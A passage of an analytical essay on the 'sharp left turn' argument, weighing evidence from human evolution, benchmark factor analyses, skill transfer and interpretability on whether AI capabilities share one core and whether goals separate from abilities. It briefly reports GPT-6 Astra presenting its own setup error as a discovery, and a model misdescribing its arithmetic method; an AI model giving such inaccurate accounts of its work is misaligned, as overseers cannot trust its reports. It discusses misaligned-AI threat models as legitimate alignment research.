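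odds of *G* after learning of *J* = odds of *G* before × P(*J* | *G*) / P(*J* | not *G*).

Suppose someone initially gives *G* a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks *G* would make the jump almost certain. If the jump had only a 10% chance without *G*, observing it raises the odds to 10 to 4, or a chance of about 71%. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain whether or not *G* is true, because culture was going to remove the bottleneck anyway. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so the chance of *G* stays at about 20%. Pope considers the world in Mowshowitz's test close to impossible, and says that observing it would break nearly all his models of how optimisation works.

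Mowshowitz is right that the evidence can't be exactly zero, but it could be tiny, and the test doesn't show otherwise. Even if an almost impossible world would change our minds, that tells us little about how much the expected one should. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the jump was without *G*, and neither writer has much to go on beyond the single case. *G* is also much broader than a general core. AIs that speed up AI research could cause a jump in capability even if each were a bundle of separate skills. Mowshowitz could therefore win this argument without strengthening the case for a core.

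### Byrnes's loop

Both sides of that exchange talk mostly about passing knowledge on. Byrnes thinks Pope has described only a third of what human progress requires. Ideas have to come from somewhere and spread, which Byrnes calls generation. People also have to select the ideas that are true or useful, and then build on them without limit, which he calls open-ended accumulation. An AI that only absorbs and recombines human knowledge has the first of these three ingredients. An AI or group of AIs with all three could go as far beyond today's knowledge as we have gone beyond ancient Egypt's.

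Byrnes's example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has given them new data. They can do this through what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas hang together, which improves with practice. Selection can also rely on outside evidence, such as experiments. Evolution works entirely by trial and error, while most human research uses both discernment and outside evidence. Pope had suggested that AIs would need to gather new data to extend their competence to a new field. Byrnes replies that without discernment, researchers would not know which data to collect or how to interpret it.

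This changes what "core" refers to. In Yudkowsky's account it is a structure inside a mind, while Byrnes's loop is a process that can run in one person's head or across thousands of people with their textbooks and laboratories. No single brain contained everything it took to reach the Moon. The loop is unified in the sense that the same scientific method worked for 17th-century physics and works for biotechnology now. But this unity is in the procedure, and it leaves open what the minds following it are like inside, including whether they could be bundles.

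The loop also helps explain why goals might diverge from behaviour. Most animals face new situations when the climate changes or another species arrives, whereas humans create their own by inventing things that did not exist in prehistoric Africa, such as ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. Byrnes, like Yudkowsky, thinks that capability survives such changes because feedback from the world corrects beliefs and plans but not values.

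Byrnes largely shares Pope's doubts about evolution as a model of AI training, so he tells a story in which a designer replaces it. Ev, a demigod, designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, including an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests them in Africa, leaves, and returns in 2025. Their brains are essentially as she designed them, but they spend their evenings in imaginary worlds on screens. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them, or Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. Ev represents the programmers of a future AI, and a human lifetime of learning represents its training.

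The story avoids Pope's objection about inefficient evolution because it involves no evolution. Byrnes discusses the story's own weaknesses. Ev stays on Mount Olympus for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their AIs and intervene. She also has no way to make fitness an explicit goal in human minds, while developers may find a way to do the equivalent with AIs. Byrnes still leans towards pessimism because he expects AIs that run the loop to keep producing ideas and options that their developers never considered. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years long.

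### The loop in 2026

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that public AI models did not have the full loop to any significant degree. They could often tell good ideas from bad ones, but they could not retain these judgments beyond their context window unless developers trained them again. He added that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own.

AI has now done so. Byrnes expected mathematics to be an easy case, because software can check a formal proof perfectly. But the software can't identify which half-finished ideas are worth pursuing. An AI that proves a conjecture that had stumped people for years probably has some discernment, unless it relies on an enormous amount of search instead.

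Pope describes in his comment how an AI might improve itself by producing many answers, having a judge pick the better ones, training on those, and repeating the process. In chess this can go on for a long time, because the rules settle who won. Most other fields have no such checker, and there Pope expects the judge's scores to drift away from real quality and the gains to stop.

Accumulation is harder to assess. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) explains that, by default, a language model remembers nothing from one conversation to the next. Byrnes argues in *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026) that a model can't acquire lasting learning by imitating people, and that it would need code that keeps retraining it. One could reply that humans made progress over centuries because each generation taught the next, even though no individual learned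 for that long. Developers can likewise train each new model on what its predecessors discovered. If they do, discoveries can accumulate across generations of models before any single model can accumulate them. So what Byrnes wrote in 2025 is out of date for mathematics, but it may stay true for longer in fields where answers are hard to check.

### Whether human values failed to carry over

Some researchers deny that evolution failed to align humans. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) proposes to judge evolution's success by the number of copies of a species' genes. By this measure, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape. He accuses Soares of criticising a detail of evolution's design while ignoring this result. Cannell would also expect, if intelligence tended to break alignment, to find traces of species that became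 intelligent and then stopped reproducing, such as ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant, but he knows of none.

His critics reply that he uses the wrong measure of success. Selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whatever happens to the total population. Suppose a gene makes its carriers have slightly more young than their neighbours, but each copy slightly reduces the number of young that everyone has. The gene will spread until every member of the species carries it, even if the species then dies out. Selection was therefore not quite selecting for a large population.

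The dispute continued in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between Cannell and a writer who goes by TekhneMakre. TekhneMakre pointed out that very few men are keen to donate sperm, although it would be an easy way to have many more children. Cannell answered that some men go to great lengths to do it, even committing crimes, and that evolution doesn't need every individual to succeed. He also didn't think it mattered that most selection takes place within a species, arguing that a large corporation mostly pursues profit even if most of its innovation comes from internal competition. By the end, TekhneMakre no longer thought it made much sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution doesn't plan ahead and has no utility function to be misaligned with, but still held that selection had pushed very hard for one thing and produced minds that pursue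 others.

Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) takes an even broader view, that selection favours whatever tends to exist. Humanity might last a very long time and spread to other galaxies, and Grace finds it striking that a few crude prehistoric urges could lead to this. A commenter objected that surviving and spreading are useful for almost any goal, so even beings that cared nothing for what selection favoured would probably do well by this standard. The same objection applies to Cannell's score. A misaligned AI might also be very good at surviving, but that would not reassure its developers.

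Soares makes two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). The modest one is that humans don't literally try to maximise their genetic fitness. He asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. A true fitness maximiser could hardly get a better offer. The bolder claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that we care about fitness, the future would not be very good. He argues for this too but accepts that it is less obvious.

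The modest claim seems right to me as a description of people, and nothing in Cannell or Grace really contradicts it.

Human evolution doesn't establish everything the sharp left turn argument needs. The AI in Soares's OpenMind story loses a restraint that it had learned. Humans never had the goal of spreading their genes, so they could not lose it. They have mostly kept the drives they did have, and still like sugar, sex and their children, but how well those drives serve fitness has changed. The human case is therefore decent evidence that training can leave a goal wrong without anyone noticing, but much weaker evidence that growing ability removes dispositions that training did instil.

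It is also unclear what would count as failing to follow evolution's aim. Soares expects that parents would still love children who gave up their genomes for silicon. But according to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, selection acts on units of heredity rather than on DNA molecules, so heredity in another material might not be a failure. Byrnes thinks human history fits either view, since Ev, his imagined designer standing in for evolution, could have designed the same humans whether it aimed to spread DNA or heredity in any material.

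Dog breeding may be a closer comparison, as *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes, because breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and the behaviour they reward. Dogs have lower resting levels of stress hormone than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Yet the essay concedes that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace humans with better owners. Nobody has bred dogs nearly as capable as their breeders, so their good behaviour can't show whether such traits would survive a great increase in ability.

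### Unity and separability in one species

The human case gives some support to unity. Brains much like those of 100,000 years ago can learn algebra, surgery and rocketry, and it would be strange if each subject had its own machinery. But a general core would have to choose actions as well as learn. A comment on *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers* describes the view, pioneered in evolutionary psychology by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby in the late 1980s, that animals and people make decisions using many specialised adaptations rather than by maximising fitness. On their account, each adaptation tracks something that used to go with fitness, such as food, mates or kin. If they are right, human motivation looks a lot like a bundle of separate mechanisms, even if human learning does not.

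A single species is very little evidence of convergence. Only an intelligent species could ask how intelligence arose, so we were bound to find one success in our own past, however rare such successes are.

Human evolution gives separability the least support. People of similar ability have very different goals, which illustrates the orthogonality thesis but doesn't show separability. Showing that would require changing what a person wants without changing their abilities, and human drives seem too involved in thinking for that. Curiosity affects what people learn, and fear affects what they notice. Taking Adderall to concentrate better changes a drive and an ability together. Cannell describes the brain as an extremely complex optimiser of proxies for fitness, and relates this to shard theory, which holds that a mind's values are many learned influences that different situations activate.

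One of Soares's own thought experiments supports the same conclusion. He imagines someone offering to remove your enjoyment of beautiful scenery because it is an inefficient route to fitness. The offer includes a replacement module that does what the enjoyment originally did, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. Without the module, you would lose an ability along with the pleasure.

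Humans are the best-known example of capability extending beyond its original purpose, but their goals and abilities are entangled. Human evolution is therefore poor evidence for a separable core. Humans have also walked on the Moon and used contraception, so a mind can do both without such a core.

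## How to tell whether one ability lies behind many skills

Unity, the property that one mechanism underlies many skills, should be easier to study in AI models than in our ancestors. Hundreds of models exist, their test scores are public, and researchers can retrain some of them and examine their internal workings. The easiest evidence to collect comes from benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks.

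Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test.

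Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. They still disagree about whether *g* causes anything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, a regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that produces the regularity. Benchmarks can establish psychometric *g*, but the sharp left turn argument needs something like psychological *g*.

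### The general factor in benchmark scores

Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities that would account for the differences between scores. If models' scores on ten tests mostly rise and fall together, a single number for each model can reproduce most of the differences. The proportion it reproduces is called the variance explained.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), the largest recent analysis, examined the scores of 156 language models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Only one factor stood out from random noise, and it explained 75% of the variance in scores. Krakauer found an even stronger factor in a much smaller sample. An early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), covered far more models, most of them small by today's standards.

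| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, raw scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

The usual figure for people is 40–60%, so the general factor seems to be stronger in language models than in humans. But the percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies used different methods and tests.

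Some analyses find more structure than a single factor captures. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) needed three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting text, to describe 29 models on 27 tasks. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), a single factor fits, but some of the remaining correlations depend on what the tasks are about. For instance, results on mathematics questions from different benchmarks correlate more strongly than the general factor predicts. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a broader set of newer benchmarks, the first component explains only about half the variance.

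Part of the factor reflects progress over time. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any sample that covers several years will show strong correlations between benchmarks. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After he removed that trend, the first factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so models released at about the same time still differ in something general. That may be the amount of computing power used to train them, which would improve all their skills at once even if those skills had no common mechanism.

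The choice of tests also matters. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because none of their 12 tests measured spatial ability. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that neuropsychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. The average over all three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with ordinary benchmarks, but accuracy on the picture version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with them. Ten models are too few to rely on either number, but the second is a hint that the general factor covers fewer abilities than its name suggests.

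Krakauer believes the factor has weakened as developers have specialised. In his four-benchmark comparison, it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains four models, which he admits is too few to confirm a change. Models released within a short period also differ less from one another, which by itself lowers correlations.

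He also looks at what remains after subtracting the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between his five tests then turn negative, and all ten average −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation beneath the general factor. But arithmetic nearly guarantees such an average. The five tests have almost equal weight in the factor, so after it is subtracted, each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. Two positive correlations do suggest some grouping of skills. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science questions (+0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (+0.53).

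### Three explanations for the same scores

Even a perfectly measured general factor would not show that one engine produces the scores. Suppose that six tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. The table of correlations then has 1 in each diagonal cell, because every test correlates perfectly with itself, and 0.5 everywhere else. Each row adds up to

1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5.

The table's largest eigenvalue is 3.5, which measures how much variance the best single combination of the tests captures. Each of the six tests has a variance of 1, so this combination, called the first component, explains 3.5 / 6 = 58% of the total. Each of the other five components has an eigenvalue of 0.5 and explains about 8%.

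A single cause can produce this table. If every score is 0.71 × *g* plus a part unique to that test, any two tests correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. The 0.71 is each test's loading, meaning how strongly it depends on *g*.

But a mind with no *g* can produce the same pattern, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised in 1916. Imagine 1,000 small skills, each independent of the rest. Every test draws on a random 500 of them, and the score is their sum. Two tests will have about 250 skills in common, half of the skills each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 250 / 500 = 0.5. The first component again explains about 58% of the variance, but here it comes entirely from the overlap between tests.

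In Thomson's model, the correlation between tests equals the fraction of the skills that each test draws on. Krakauer's five benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.71 after he removes the time trend, so each would have to use about 71% of the available skills. That is a lot of overlap, but it isn't absurd for language models, because almost every benchmark requires them to read English, follow instructions, keep track of intermediate results and answer in the right format.

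The mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, gets there by a third route. The skills begin as independent, but each helps the others to grow, as reading helps a child learn history and history gives her more reason to read. In a simple version, the final level of skill *i* is

*x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *K*<sub>*i*</sub> + *m* × (the sum of the other five skills),

where *K*<sub>*i*</sub> is the level the skill would reach without help and *m* is the strength of the help. If the six values of *K* are independent and vary equally, then *m* = 0.116 gives a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of skills. The table is the same as before, with the same 58%.

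All three explanations predict the same table, so no amount of data on those six tests could distinguish them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to language models, therefore describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

The two explanations have different implications for the sharp left turn. If one general ability produces the correlations, it should also work in fields that no benchmark covers. If the correlations come from overlap, an AI will do well in a new field only to the extent that the field requires skills the AI already has. Designing a new organism, for example, may require skills it lacks. An AI with enough overlapping skills could still do surprisingly well in new fields, because most of them are partly familiar.

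Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, with a "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Psychologists don't have to worry about the contingent possibility, but with AI models, benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second component in Epoch's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at acting on a computer over many steps but comparatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on tasks of this kind, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

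### Whether training on one skill improves others

The explanations do make different predictions about what happens when someone changes one skill. If a single cause lies behind the scores, strengthening it should raise every score. In Thomson's model, improving all 500 skills behind one test raises the score on each other test by about half as much, and real tests that have less in common should gain less. In the mutualism example, raising one skill's own limit *K* improves each other skill by about a fifth as much as it improves that skill. All the models allow transfer, so telling them apart requires measuring how widely the gains spread and whether they shrink as tasks become less alike.

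Computer code is a good test because it looks so unlike ordinary prose. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared otherwise similar models pre-trained with and without code. Adding code improved natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%, relative to training on text alone. Results were more mixed in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024), where a higher proportion of code helped with mathematics and with tasks that require structured output, but could harm performance on grammar and real-world knowledge. Some of that harm may arise because, when the total amount of training is fixed, training on more code means training on less of everything else.

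In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that developers had trained further for reasoning. They found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not carried the gains over to other fields. In a controlled experiment, they then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by different methods. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other domains, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities.

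The subject matter here was the same and the extent of transfer depended on the training method, so a failure to transfer is not good evidence that two skills have nothing in common. Imitation may improve a model's mathematics while disturbing machinery that other tasks rely on. The gains from reinforcement learning are better evidence for shared machinery, because that training included no other subjects that could explain them. But the shared machinery might have been modest. Working through a problem in steps and checking each one helps in almost every subject, and a model could have picked up these habits in pre-training and then learned to use them more often.

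*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests how far such gains reach. The team trained models with reinforcement learning in six domains and measured how training in each affected performance in the others. The models improved easily at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pre-training data, when trained in other domains. To improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables, which are rarer in that data, they needed training in the domain itself.

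Training on one subject helped with another mainly when the model had already seen plenty of the second, which looks more like Thomson's overlapping skills than like a general engine. Soares's prediction, by contrast, is about an AI that masters a field in which it had little or no practice. However, the models in these experiments were small compared with the leading ones of 2026, so someone who expects a core to form only at higher levels of ability would not expect to find one in them.

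### How uneven current models are

If one mechanism produced most of a model's skills, two models with the same overall ability should perform about equally on a new set of tasks. Epoch AI has run something close to this test. Its Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same score. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Each model met 65% of the requirements on average, so two models with nearly equal index scores also did equally well on these tasks.

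We would expect a tie if a single mechanism lay behind the skills, but two bundles with many of the same skills could also tie. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the two in the title. None met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

The models' failures are more informative than their averages. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the missing answers as an important discovery about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. But when it had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many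 examples to follow, it included so much information that the result was hard to read.

Models also specialise by field. Lee breaks the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall against Fable 5.1's 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. These differences are small on a scale where GPT-5, released in 2025, scores about 150. Both models improved greatly in both fields, as we would expect if a general factor lay behind them, and differed slightly in where they were strongest. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from 11 domains such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was still poor at software engineering.

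The gaps are larger in paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and audio, and counts a project as automated if human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reaches 15.8% in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a rapid improvement, but still a low score for a model that does expert work in other fields. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the current state "Jagged AGI", in which a model is often as good as an expert but falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

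Sometimes a model's ability depends on the format of the task. In another test that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted, the model searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it can already rule out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as pictures, and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information. The 11 people who took the test did about equally well in either format. If GPT-5 has a general mechanism for keeping track of hidden objects, pictures alone did not engage it reliably. Among the stronger models, most errors were mistakes in tracking the boxes, which counts against the simpler explanation that GPT-5 misread the pictures.

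Uneven skills don't rule out a core. People's skills are uneven too, and we don't conclude that a brilliant historian who can't draw lacks general intelligence. A general mechanism still needs knowledge and senses, which it may lack in some fields. Unevenness does count against the stronger claim that an AI that becomes excellent at mathematics and programming will become excellent at everything else at the same time. The sharp left turn argument needs skill to extend to enough dangerous fields, but not to every field, since an AI could endanger the world while remaining bad at graphic design.

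### What researchers find inside models

Transfer and test scores are indirect evidence about mechanisms. Interpretability researchers study the mechanisms directly by observing which parts of a network are active during a task and altering those parts to see what happens.

Arithmetic is a natural place to look for a general procedure, because schoolchildren learn one. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for one in several language models and instead found a small set of important neurons, the network's basic units, that each apply a simple rule of thumb. One neuron might respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range, and another when the answer has a certain remainder after division. Each makes some answers more likely. No single rule is enough to solve a problem, but many together usually favour the right answer. The team found that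 this unordered combination explains most of the models' accuracy.

This is a very small bundle, and it shows how a system can be good at something without having the procedure a person would use. It differs from both programs in the earlier 222 + 222 example, one of which carried digits while the other looked up each sum in a table. The neurons generalise, because a rule about a range of numbers covers sums the model has never seen. But they would probably work less well on numbers far larger than those in training, whereas carrying digits works for numbers of any length.

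In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a mixture of this kind in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when they traced how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is around 92. Another uses the final 6 and 9 to work out only that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition but not what the researchers observed.

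The same study has some of the best evidence for sharing. The model had learned a piece of arithmetic once and was using it wherever it was useful. The component that adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one of them, the model was predicting the year in a scientific journal citation, which it could work out by adding the volume number to the year the journal began.

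A model's skills in different languages also share components. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features, for smallness and for the idea of an opposite, were active in all three, while separate features determined the language of the answer. Replacing the feature for "opposite" with one for "synonym" made the model give a synonym in every language. A bundle of separate English, French and Chinese skills would not respond this way. What a model learns about a concept in one language can therefore be available in another, which is the kind of transfer that unity predicts.

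Different tasks can share machinery too. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model. One was to work out who received something in a sentence about two people, and the other was to name the colour of an object from a list. Attention heads are components that move information from one word to another, and about 78% of those that mattered were the same for both tasks. The model was much worse at the colour task, and the researchers suspected that it was failing to use some of the shared machinery properly. When they made four attention heads behave as in the other task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

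That experiment supports the idea that skills share components, but it also complicates it. The model already had nearly every component it needed for the colour task, yet it got half the answers wrong because it didn't always use them in the right context. Such failures may partly explain why models are so uneven across skills. They also mean that a small change could suddenly improve a skill that had looked weak, which is how Krakovna and colleagues thought a jump in capability might happen.

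These findings suggest a large stock of small parts, some of which serve many tasks, rather than a single general ability or a set of wholly separate skills. Thomson's model describes this better than Spearman's does. But a model completes most of the tasks in these studies in a few steps, and Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with whatever combines thousands of such steps into a plan. A network might use one planner for everything from chemistry to persuasion and still add numbers with a collection of rules of thumb, just as people plan their lives with brains full of specialised circuits.

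## How to tell whether goals can change while abilities stay

An AI that uses the same machinery for many skills could still have its goals mixed into that machinery, so separability needs its own test. A researcher can alter a system so that it pursues a different goal and check that it is as able as before, then change what the system can do and check that it still pursues the same goal. Both results should hold in many situations.

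Finding that one ability can fail while another survives is only half of the test. Alcohol takes away people's tact before their ability to walk, but this doesn't show that the two use separate machinery, because tact may simply be more delicate. It helps to find the reverse case too, such as somebody with a sprained ankle who is as tactful as ever. Neuropsychologists look for pairs of patients with opposite impairments and call the pattern a double dissociation.

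The robot with a world model *M* and a utility function *U* passes this test easily, because changing the values in *U* redirects it without making it less capable. Scrambling *M* would make it get lost, but its goal would still be to reach the kitchen. Trained networks don't have parts labelled *M* and *U*, so researchers have to find something inside them that plays one of these roles and then edit it.

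### How the test can mislead

Researchers usually check a language model's ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A model could keep its score but lose the ability to run a month-long project, because the exam doesn't test work of that length.

Researchers can also easily mistake a change in habit for a change in goal. A model that stops opening its replies with "Great question!" has the same goals as before. A goal should lead to different behaviour in different situations, and a system that has one will look for another way to achieve it when somebody blocks the usual one.

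Networks often store the same information more than once, so if a researcher deletes one copy and nothing happens, that part may still have been involved in the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing to reach something may lack the ability rather than the goal. So an edit that damages planning can look like one that removes a goal.

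### Networks that plan

Small networks that play games are a good place to start, because their goals are simple and researchers can examine them in detail. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

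In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between two paths, the network reached the cheese 71% of the time. The team could predict its choice with 82% accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths split. Straight-line distance mattered even after the team accounted for the number of steps. That is odd for a planner, because being close to the cheese through a wall doesn't make the route any shorter. It looks more as if seeing cheese nearby triggers pursuit of it, as in a bundle.

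Mini and colleagues then looked at 128 channels halfway through the network. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid over the maze, and 11 of them track the cheese. The team replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was in a different place. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels could send the network towards a square the team chose.

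The edits gave only partial control. Averaged over all the squares of a 13-by-13 maze, the network took each step towards the chosen square with a probability of about 0.65, or 0.70 if the team edited all 11 channels. At 0.65 per step, it would follow a ten-step path without a wrong turn about 1% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the team hadn't found.

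These edits probably didn't change a goal at all. In another experiment, the team computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which is closer to editing *M*, the network's representation of where things are, than to editing *U*. Adding the vector didn't make the network pursue cheese more strongly, as it should have if the vector controlled the strength of that goal.

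Sokoban is a harder game. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a trained agent makes plans. They could read from its internal activity which way it planned to walk or push a box at each square. They then built levels with a short and a long route and edited the plan so that the agent would take the long one. This worked 90–99% of the time for the agent's own path and 56–81% for the path of a box, depending on the layer they edited. Random edits of similar size worked 28–34% and 4–32% of the time, respectively.

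An attempt counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level. In successful attempts, the agent therefore kept its ability after the edit, but it also kept its goal, because it was still putting boxes on targets.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such an agent plans. The agent extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, cuts off those that run into walls, and lets the strongest remaining path suppress the others. When the team multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. This is an example of the reverse half of the test, in which the ability grows and the aim stays the same, although the result covers one level rather than many situations.

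The same agent also prefers short routes, and this preference is much harder to separate from its abilities. Taufeeque and colleagues found no stored value that favours short routes. The preference is a by-product of how the agent plans. It extends paths a few squares at a time, so a short path usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses competing paths. Making the agent prefer longer routes would require changing how it plans.

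### A planner that overrules itself

In chess, a preference and a plan can conflict. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, has a network that proposes moves in a single pass and a separate search program that explores where they lead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network looks ahead even without the search program. In puzzles it solves, they could read its best move two turns later from its internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the information on the square where that later move would land typically reduced the chance of the right first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found look-ahead of up to seven moves, though it varied greatly with the position.

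Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles in which the network finds the winning move in its middle layers but then plays a different one. Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually makes a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead works normally, and in 97% of cases its own estimate of who will win favours the winning move, but its last layers are biased towards safe play.

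When the team steered the network to give less weight to its opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously got wrong and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Caution is a preference, but it is also part of playing chess well, so changing it improved the network's ability on some puzzles and worsened it on others.

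In Soares's account, planning overrides the reflexes that an AI learned in training, whereas here a reflex overrides the plan. However, Sandmann and colleagues also ran the whole engine, which found the winning moves with enough search, and the network's caution only slowed it down. That is closer to what Soares expects, since he is concerned with planning that keeps getting stronger. But caution in chess is a rule of thumb for winning, and with more search the engine overrides it in order to win. The chess results don't show whether more search would also override a restraint on what an AI will do to win.

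### Retargeting the search

If a network's goal could be swapped, developers could replace it with one they chose. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposes to "just retarget the search". He assumes that a capable AI will contain a general search process, which can look for ways to reach many different goals, and internal concepts that match human ones, such as what its user intends. Developers would find both and connect the search to the concept, so they would no longer have to worry that training had given the AI some other goal. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

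The proposal needs separability, and the comments under it are largely an argument about whether efficient search can have it. Take A\*, a standard method for finding routes. It explores first the square *n* with the lowest value of

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

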